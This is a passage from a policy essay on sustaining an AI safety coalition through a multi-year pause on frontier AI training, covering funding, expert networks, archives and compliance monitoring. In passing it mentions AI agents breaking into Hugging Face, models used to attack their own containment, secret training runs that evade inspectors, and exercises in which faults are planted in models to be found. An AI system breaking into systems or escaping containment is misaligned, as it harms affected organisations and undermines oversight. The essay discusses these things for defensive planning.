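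Regulators also tend to adopt the language of their office, as officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, development could resume once an AI agency had written its rules, so former campaigners working there would be helping to end the pause they had campaigned for. Those who thought the rules too weak would need allies outside government who were free to say so.

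### Skills without new models

The women who lobbied Congress in 1964 could still use much of what they had learned in the 1920s, because Congress worked in much the same way. Knowledge of AI goes out of date faster. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a six-week delay as very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

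A pause would slow this ageing, because knowledge of a model becomes obsolete mainly when somebody builds a better one. After ten years without a better model, a person who understood the last generation would still be up to date. The skills most at risk are those that people can practise only during a large training run, such as noticing that a model has begun to behave dangerously halfway through. Other skills would be easier to maintain. For example, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and a team could keep doing that with existing models.

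The coalition's expertise could become outdated if a pause allowed small-scale research, as Anthropic's delay does, because methods might improve for years while its experts kept studying old systems. Outsiders would also depend on companies for access to models and computing power, and a company with no new model to release would have less reason to cooperate with them.

Technical skill would probably be easier to keep during a pause than in the present race if experts kept their access. Without that access, they might come to resemble the older residents of Belmont House, whose ample experience came mostly from a campaign that was over.

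### Employees who lose their jobs or their access

Employees of AI labs can see what their company is building before outsiders can. The National Woman's Party had no comparable insiders and had little need for them, because its opponents testified at public hearings.

During a pause of many years, some of these employees would probably lose their jobs, because companies would need fewer people to train new models. Others would change jobs within the company. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring during its delay, and Diario TI reports that more than 100 others will follow, including some leaders of its capabilities work. But a company that hopes to resume training in January has good reason to keep its researchers, and it would have much less reason to do so in the fifth year of a pause.

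Even employees who kept their jobs might stop speaking out. Nearly a quarter of the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were anonymous at its launch, even though the statement was mild enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse. Publicly defending a pause that reduced their employer's profits would take more courage, and employees who owned shares would have a personal reason to want it to end. Unlike the French unions that sheltered LCR members, a laboratory under a pause would have a strong interest in defeating the core's aim.

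People who left AI companies would lose access to internal models and incident reports, and each year they would know less about what their old employer was doing. A list of signatures also doesn't give them meetings, officers or a reason to stay in touch. This difference would make a core group harder to keep, and it would affect the members the coalition could least easily replace.

### Weeks in which to respond

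After decades of waiting, the National Woman's Party had 54 days between its resolution on the civil rights bill and the House vote on adding "sex" to the bill. The core of an AI safety coalition might have to respond just as fast, and to an event that its opponents had timed or hidden.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after its September pause, but did not announce this until 23 October. A legal pause would presumably include inspections, but inspectors could miss a restart, especially in another country. Amodei has warned that any agreement with authoritarian governments must address the risk of secret non-compliance, according to NDTV Profit. He also estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a country that is behind could take the lead by secretly breaking a pause for a year.

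If a secret training run took five months and inspectors discovered it after four, the coalition would have one month to persuade governments to act. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin around Coxon's warning, which suggests that volunteers would come forward in time. But protesters cannot establish whether a training run exists, so someone officials already trust has to be able to interpret the evidence.

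The short warning makes a standing core more necessary than it was for the women's movement. It also makes that core harder to maintain, because members would have to stay alert through years in which nothing happened. Most American peace groups were not ready for the Gulf crisis of 1990, even though their movement had peaked only a few years earlier.

A pause could also end lawfully. Repealing a statute takes hearings and votes, which would give the coalition months to organise, but a president who stopped enforcing it might give no notice.

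The San Francisco protesters wanted a treaty between Washington and Beijing, but independent groups could put pressure only on Washington, because Chinese citizens cannot freely organise marches against their government's AI policy. Warnings that China had breached the treaty would have to come from intelligence agencies, inspectors or scientists with colleagues in China. Western and Soviet scientists had similar contacts through Pugwash during the Cold War.

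### A following that hardly exists yet

Much of the AI safety coalition has never had a mass following, so strictly speaking it could not enter abeyance. More people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter than belonged to SANE in 1958, but signing a letter takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to attending meetings.

Groups that have never had a large following have less to lose when the public stops paying attention. MIRI worked for most of its 26 years with little public notice, so it has shown that it can last without a movement around it. A small past following probably makes it easier to keep a core of committed members, but it would make a revival harder. The coalition would have few former members to call back, so it would have to mobilise most people for the first time.

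An AI safety coalition might draw supporters from larger organisations, as the nuclear freeze did. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Teachers and actors have their own reasons to worry about AI, such as its effects on their pupils and jobs, and those reasons would remain during a pause because existing models would still be in use. But an endorsement doesn't commit a union to spend money or staff time, and none of these organisations has yet had to choose between this cause and its ordinary work.

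The coalition's present size may also be a poor guide to its size when a pause begins. Congress is unlikely to pass anything like the Sanders and Casar bill without far more public pressure than a few hundred marchers can produce. A pause won through that pressure would leave behind a mass movement, which could then decline much as the suffrage and test-ban campaigns did. But two presidents could also agree on a pause after a serious accident, with hardly any movement behind them. The coalition would then have experts, contacts and some money to preserve but no mass following, and studies of abeyance offer much less guidance for that situation.

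## Which structures could an AI safety coalition maintain during a pause, and at what cost?

An AI safety coalition could probably run a small office, hold a yearly gathering, keep an archive and publicly monitor compliance for about $1 million a year, judging by what similar bodies cost in 2025 and 2026. Employing forty experts would cost more than ten times as much, so other institutions would have to pay most of them.

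PauseAI has come closest to proposing such a plan. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes argued in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement must build its organisation before a political opening comes, because there will be no time afterwards. They were planning mainly to win a pause, although they also hoped a movement would deter violations of one. Suggestions below without a named source are inferences from earlier movements.

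| Structure | What it would preserve | Yearly test |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat with a reserve fund | Contacts, and the authority to speak for the coalition | Can staff reach 50 named people within a day, unannounced, and pay the next two years' bills? |
| Expert posts in other institutions | Technical knowledge and credibility with officials | Has any of the experts publicly disagreed with an employer this year? |
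| Training on existing models | Practical skill | Can a team made up mostly of recent recruits find faults that an outsider has planted in a model? |
| Yearly gathering | Friendships, shared identity and a supply of recruits | How many of last year's newcomers are still active? |
| Archive | Evidence, draft laws and campaign methods | Can a newcomer prepare a briefing from it in a day without asking its authors? |
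| Public watch on compliance | The ability to notice a breach and agree on a response | How long did the watch take to notice the last known incident? |

### A secretariat and its reserve

A secretariat of three to six people would keep the contact list current, visit legislators, organise the gathering and decide who speaks for the coalition in an emergency. Belmont House and its invested funds served much the same purpose for the National Woman's Party. The main weakness is that whoever controls the office also controls the coalition's name, money and contacts.

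Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported in September 2026 that PauseAI Global and its American counterpart had recently split on bitter terms. PauseAI's charter lets the global body withdraw a national chapter's right to use the name. This power protects the message, but Alice Paul's side won the 1947 fight in the National Woman's Party by holding much the same assets, and it drove out some of the party's most experienced people. The coalition should therefore agree before a pause starts on who elects the secretariat's board and who keeps the contact list if the members fall out.

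Suppose the secretariat costs $1.5 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If its fund earns 2 per cent above inflation and pays the bill at the end of each year, the sum it needs for ten years is

1.5 × (1 − 1.02⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.02 ≈ $13.5 million.

With no return, the ten-year fund would need $15 million, so investment returns matter little over that period. To last indefinitely on a yearly draw of 4 per cent, the fund would need $37.5 million and a return of 4 per cent above inflation. At the 2 per cent assumed for the ten-year fund, $37.5 million would run out after 35 years.

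Published budgets suggest that $1.5 million is a comfortable allowance. Da Rui and Fournes give three annual budgets for PauseAI. With $300,000, it could keep its executive team and hold two conferences. About $1 million would add regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser, and about $3.5 million would pay for a larger staff and its first paid campaigns. On the same assumptions as before, ten years at these levels would cost $2.7 million, $9 million and $31 million respectively. Miller puts the cost of PauseAI UK's whole operation at about £100,000 a year.

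The lower figures come from fundraising appeals, but PauseAI had in fact operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. Such a budget might not be enough to keep staff for ten years. Someone who expects to win in two years may accept a low salary that she would refuse in the seventh year of a pause, when she has children and a mortgage.

Few of these groups seem to have sizeable reserves. PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026. Its global body could pay for the British branch only until the end of June, though the branch still held a march in November. A large gift to the cause may not be available to the group that needs it. The Future of Life Institute had $2.9 million in cash at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026). Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, puts the institute's spending in 2024 at $17 million, so the cash would have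 covered about two months at that rate. Related organisations keep separate accounts and may hold much more, but the institute's staff would depend on those organisations continuing to pay.

A shortage of money also affects what groups are willing to do. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that groups without secure funding can become so used to scarcity that they fail to act when they have the chance. Gates founded a grassroots group and sympathises with others, but the argument is plausible, because a secretariat choosing in a crisis between chartering buses and paying next month's salaries may well choose the salaries.

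### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Much of the field's money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from it, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists on its *Support us* page at least $34.6 million from the same funder between March 2025 and October 2026. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several of the six structures could weaken at once.

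The next large donations depend on AI companies' share prices. KSL reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter on his draft would have guessed a probability above 10 per cent. Chen also suspects that established donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI.

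A pause could cause the crash that Chen describes, since investors have paid for growth that the pause would prevent. The coalition's income would then fall just as it started to need a reserve. But even if the founders' pledge lost 80 per cent of its value, it would still be worth about $22 billion, and a $13.5 million fund would take less than 0.1 per cent of that. The greater danger is that donors who had lost four-fifths of their fortune to a pause would want it to end.

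Donors can reduce this danger by giving the money before a pause begins, with no right to take it back. The secretariat would then have to keep it out of AI shares. If the ten-year fund lost half its value in the first year, it would run out during the fifth.

Money can also do harm if it arrives too fast. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that if new AI wealth passes through the handful of advocacy groups now in Washington, it will provoke opponents and discredit the issue, so he recommends supporting a wider range of groups. A sensible version for a coalition in a quiet period would be to take no more than a quarter of its income from any one donor and to publish the large gifts it receives in a list like Epoch AI's.

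Membership dues cannot replace large donors, since a thousand members paying $50 each would cover only a thirtieth of a $1.5 million budget. They are still worth collecting because a drop in dues would be a warning sign. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, which makes it the first chapter to support itself.

### Experts on other payrolls

Universities, unions, professional societies and public AI institutes could employ people who understand frontier models and want strict limits on them. Randall Forsberg learned arms control this way, at a Swedish institute and at MIT, before she wrote the call for a nuclear freeze. These experts would teach, advise or test systems for their employers, and meet a few times a year to compare what they had learned.

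The coalition could not afford to employ them itself. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff at this research group, or about $317,000 each, including overheads. Forty such posts would cost $12.7 million a year, and a ten-year fund for them would need about $114 million. If other institutions paid the salaries, the coalition would only have to pay for travel, meetings and perhaps a few fellowships.

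Suppose a network has 40 experts and 15 per cent leave each year, which is an assumed rate. If nobody replaces them, half will have gone in a little over four years, and about 8 will remain after ten (40 × 0.85¹⁰). Keeping the number at 40 takes 6 recruits a year, and after ten years about 32 of the 40 would have joined since the pause began. With only 3 recruits a year, the network would shrink to 24 after ten years and eventually settle at 20. A network of experts therefore depends on training new people, and a list of those who were prominent in 2026 would soon be of little use.

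Some possible employers have already taken a public position on AI. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American union federation's technology body, has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. A union could employ an analyst to advise its negotiators on workplace AI, which would give the analyst reason to stay informed during a pause. Astral Codex Ten mentions attempts to organise a safety-focused labour union and a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff across the major companies. It also reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was founding an institute and hoped to hire 30 to 100 mathematicians for AI safety by September 2027. These efforts were all new in September 2026, so nobody knows whether they will last.

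Public institutes offer better access to models but depend on governments. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute recruited leading technical staff from AI companies, but also that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI. Leicht calls the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, "embattled". If half the forty experts worked for one agency, twenty could lose their jobs in a single budget cut.

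The coalition would need a different arrangement in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety groups there have almost no money, and that the charity law places charitable work under the Communist Party's leadership. Chinese experts would therefore mostly have to work in universities, state bodies or companies that sell safety services. They could still keep in touch with Western colleagues.

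Experts who work inside institutions may also lose their independence. Transformer describes the worry that companies use safety staff for "safetywashing", pointing to them as proof of responsibility while building ever more powerful models. A contract can guarantee the right to publish, but the employer can decline to renew it. Spreading the experts among employers with different interests protects them better, because if a laboratory silences one, a university or union employee can still speak.

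The coalition also should not ask every expert to join the campaign. Fournes says that people such as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. As a result, PauseAI has fewer famous supporters today. But in a dispute over whether someone had broken the pause, officials might be more likely to believe an expert who had never campaigned for it.

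### Practice on old models

People who test AI systems need to keep testing them. Twice a year, the coalition could ask an outsider to plant a hidden fault in an existing model and give several teams a week to find it. It could also give teams incomplete evidence of a secret training run and ask what they would tell a minister. James Lawson's workshops before the Nashville sit-ins are the closest precedent.

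The exercises could use existing training programmes. Most of these run once or twice a year, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). But they prepare people for jobs in a growing field. If a pause cut the number of jobs, applications would probably fall, and organisers would have to recruit people who wanted to learn the skill while pursuing another career.

The terms of the pause would determine how much practice was legal. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), proposes a halt that could last for decades. People could keep using existing AI technology, but training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be banned, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone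 could train smaller models freely. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a practice model trained without approval could use up to about one four-hundredth as much computing.

That is enough for teaching. The draft would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could complete 10²² operations in roughly one to three weeks, judging by their published speed.

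Research restrictions might be a greater obstacle. The same draft would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) leaves the boundary open but suggests that a ban might cover methods for training a model across many scattered sites. Inspectors would want to understand these methods because a cheater might use them. The coalition would therefore need to secure an exemption for supervised defensive research while legislators were writing the law, because it would have far less influence five years later.

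Even practice that is legal during a pause has a serious weakness, because a team may become excellent at finding faults in 2026 models but miss those in a model built in secret. An outsider who designs new exercises each year would help, but could only plant faults that someone has already imagined.

### A gathering that brings in strangers

PauseAI already trains organisers at conferences. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended its meeting in Brussels in early 2026. According to da Rui and Fournes, participants founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks, and others ran the largest AI safety events held in Czechia that year. The organisers want each person they train to train others, so that a chapter survives when its leader moves away. PauseAI reported these results itself, at a time when public interest was rising. During a pause, the same method would have to work with fewer volunteers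 and no obvious emergency.

Personal contact matters because belief alone rarely gets people to take part in anything risky or demanding. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants he studied believed in the campaign, but those who went differed from the rest mainly in their ties to other participants and their earlier experience of organising. A newcomer who makes three friends at a yearly meeting may agree to help when they ask her six years later, even if she would have ignored the same request in an email.

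Bloomington's annual women's music festival did something similar for local feminists after 1982. Such a gathering risks becoming a reunion, like the evenings at Belmont House. To prevent this, organisers could reserve half the places for people who have never attended, and give each of them a task and a named contact before they go home. To maintain its size, a core of 100 that loses 15 people a year needs 15 newcomers who stay. If one in four stays, it has to invite 60.

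The coalition would also have to recruit beyond its usual supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. Recruiting more widely would bring in people with other priorities. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other harms from AI. During a pause, such people might be easier to recruit than those motivated by fear of future systems. But they could vote to turn the coalition into a campaign about jobs or chatbots. Newcomers should therefore help run things from the start but vote on the coalition's central aim only after, say, two years.

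### An archive that someone can use

Scher and colleagues have already written the most important document for an archive. Their report contains the full text of an example agreement (with commentary and links to existing treaties), a staged plan for reaching it, and methods for finding AI chips. They acknowledge that governments lack the will to adopt the agreement now, but argue that leaders will need something ready once they decide to act. Alice Paul's Equal Rights Amendment was similarly ready when Congress took it seriously in 1970.

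The archive should also record why governments paused. A legislator elected in 2036 might have been a teenager when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and lobbyists would tell her that the danger had always been exaggerated. She would need the incident reports, the companies' admissions and a fair account of the predictions that turned out wrong. Whistleblowers' evidence would have to stay sealed, perhaps at a university library with rules for releasing it.

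Upkeep is cheap. The resource site AISafety.com runs on about $100,000 a year, which pays for one full-time and one part-time employee, according to its *About us* page. A fund to cover ten years at that rate would need about $900,000.

Even a complete archive can mislead people if its numbers are out of date. As training methods improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations might be far too high ten years later. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could weaken their whole scheme. An archivist should store each number with its date, the reasoning behind it, and the conditions that would make it obsolete. Every year, someone who has never seen the archive should try to draft a bill or plan a campaign from it, and the archivist should rewrite whatever that person could not follow.

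### A watch with agreed conditions

Landmine Monitor is the closest precedent for publicly monitoring compliance with a pause. A coalition of campaign groups has published it since 1999 to track whether governments are complying with the 1997 treaty that bans landmines. A similar report on an AI pause could record whether the inspectorate has filled its posts, how many declared data centres it has visited, which incidents governments have disclosed and whether anyone has weakened the rules.

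Some of the information might be public. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a US government body, asked one of its members, Emil Michael, to set up ways of reporting AI incidents. The watch's main weakness is that governments would keep the best evidence secret. The watch could more easily check whether inspectors were doing their work than find a hidden computer.

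It would also need to work faster as the years passed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that under a five-year pause between the United States and China, computing power would keep growing even if both sides complied. A secret project could then catch up to the most advanced pre-pause models sooner. If the project's computing power grew by half each year, a training run that took twelve months at the start of the pause would take about seven weeks after five years (arithmetic). A yearly report would be too slow by then, so staff would have to check some indicators every week, probably when the public was least interested.

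The coalition should decide before the pause what would make it call its supporters back. For example, it could do so if inspectors confirm a forbidden training run, if a government keeps inspectors out of a site for 60 days, or if a legislature schedules a vote to lift the limits before developers have met published safety requirements. *Open Thread 451* describes a useful model for calling them back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is collecting pledges for a march on Washington that it will hold only if 100,000 people sign up. Nobody has to fear turning up almost alone, and organisers learn early whether they have enough support. The pledges would need renewing, though, because people who signed in 2026 might have moved, died or changed their minds by 2034.

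PauseAI's rapid-response system is still far from this. PauseAI has used it once, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model came out, and volunteers said the message helped them understand and explain the news. A real breach would also require them to act.

Critics could fairly object that people paid to look for danger have an interest in finding it. The watch's staff would get more attention and donations after an alarm, and might lose their jobs if the pause ended safely. Even honest staff would raise many false alarms if breaches were rare. Suppose a serious breach has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, the watch notices nine breaches in ten, and it wrongly raises the alarm in 5 per cent of years without a breach. Over 1,000 years, it would raise 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones.

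Requiring a second, independent source with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about two, but the watch would then miss about ten of the 50 breaches instead of five. That is probably a reasonable trade-off before calling out 100,000 people, who would be unlikely to come a third time after two false alarms. A single source could still justify asking inspectors for an explanation.

Published criteria limit how far staff can interpret the evidence to suit themselves. The criteria must also state what would convince the coalition that development could safely resume. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have let developers resume once they had analysed the dangerous capabilities behind a pause and put adequate precautions in place. The 2025 open letter against superintelligence asked for "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Such phrases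 are very vague, so the coalition would need to say which experts it would ask and how much agreement would be enough.

Clear criteria would also help a coalition oppose sham self-regulation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* warned that AI companies might set up a sham body to regulate themselves, get it a say in which research is allowed, and use it to block everyone else's research while continuing their own. A coalition that had asked only for "oversight" might find it hard to explain why it objected to this body, but if it had already published its criteria, it could show which ones the body failed to meet.

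The coalition should also set a date to review or close its own organisation. Outside reviewers could apply the yearly tests in the fifth year, and the secretariat could close in the tenth unless members voted to renew it. Opponents would learn the closing date and might wait for it, so it should fall at least a year after the next decision on whether to continue the pause.

### What to fund first

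The table estimates the cost of each structure for which published costs give a rough guide. The ten-year sums assume the same 2 per cent return as before.

| Structure | Guide to the cost | Yearly cost | Ten-year fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat and gatherings | PauseAI's survival budget | $300,000 | $2.7 million |
| Archive | AISafety.com | $100,000 | $0.9 million |
| Watch with two analysts | Forethought's cost per person | $634,000 | $5.7 million |
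| Forty expert posts, if the coalition paid | Forethought's cost per person | $12.7 million | $114 million |

The coalition should fund the secretariat and the gathering first, because every other structure needs someone to organise it and someone new to take it over. PauseAI's $300,000 covers two conferences a year, so holding only one gathering would leave a little for emergencies. Even with no more money than this, the secretariat should write down its conditions for calling supporters back, which costs almost nothing.

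The archive comes second. It is cheap, and most of the work is easiest before a pause, while the people who wrote the laws and investigated the incidents are still in their jobs and remember what happened. If donors offered one grant with no promise of more, the archive would probably be the best use of it, since documents last longer without funding than an office does.

The watch would come next. Its two analysts cost more than the secretariat and archive together, but they would give the core a reason to stay alert and regular work that outsiders could use. The first three rows come to about $1.03 million a year ($9.3 million for ten years), or about two-thirds of the $1.5 million a year assumed earlier. The remaining $470,000 or so a year could pay for training exercises and a few fellowships for experts in countries where no institution would employ them.

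Training ranks fourth because technical knowledge goes out of date more slowly during a pause, and because public inspectors would get much of their practice on the job. Paid expert posts rank last only because they are expensive. Persuading a university or union to create one takes little more than the secretariat's time, so the coalition should start doing that at once.

Someone who thinks technical skill is the hardest thing to rebuild could reasonably put the experts first. That order would be better if the pause had no inspectorate, or one that the AI companies controlled. The coalition would then need its own people to judge whether anyone was cheating, and $634,000 a year for two analysts would be far too little.
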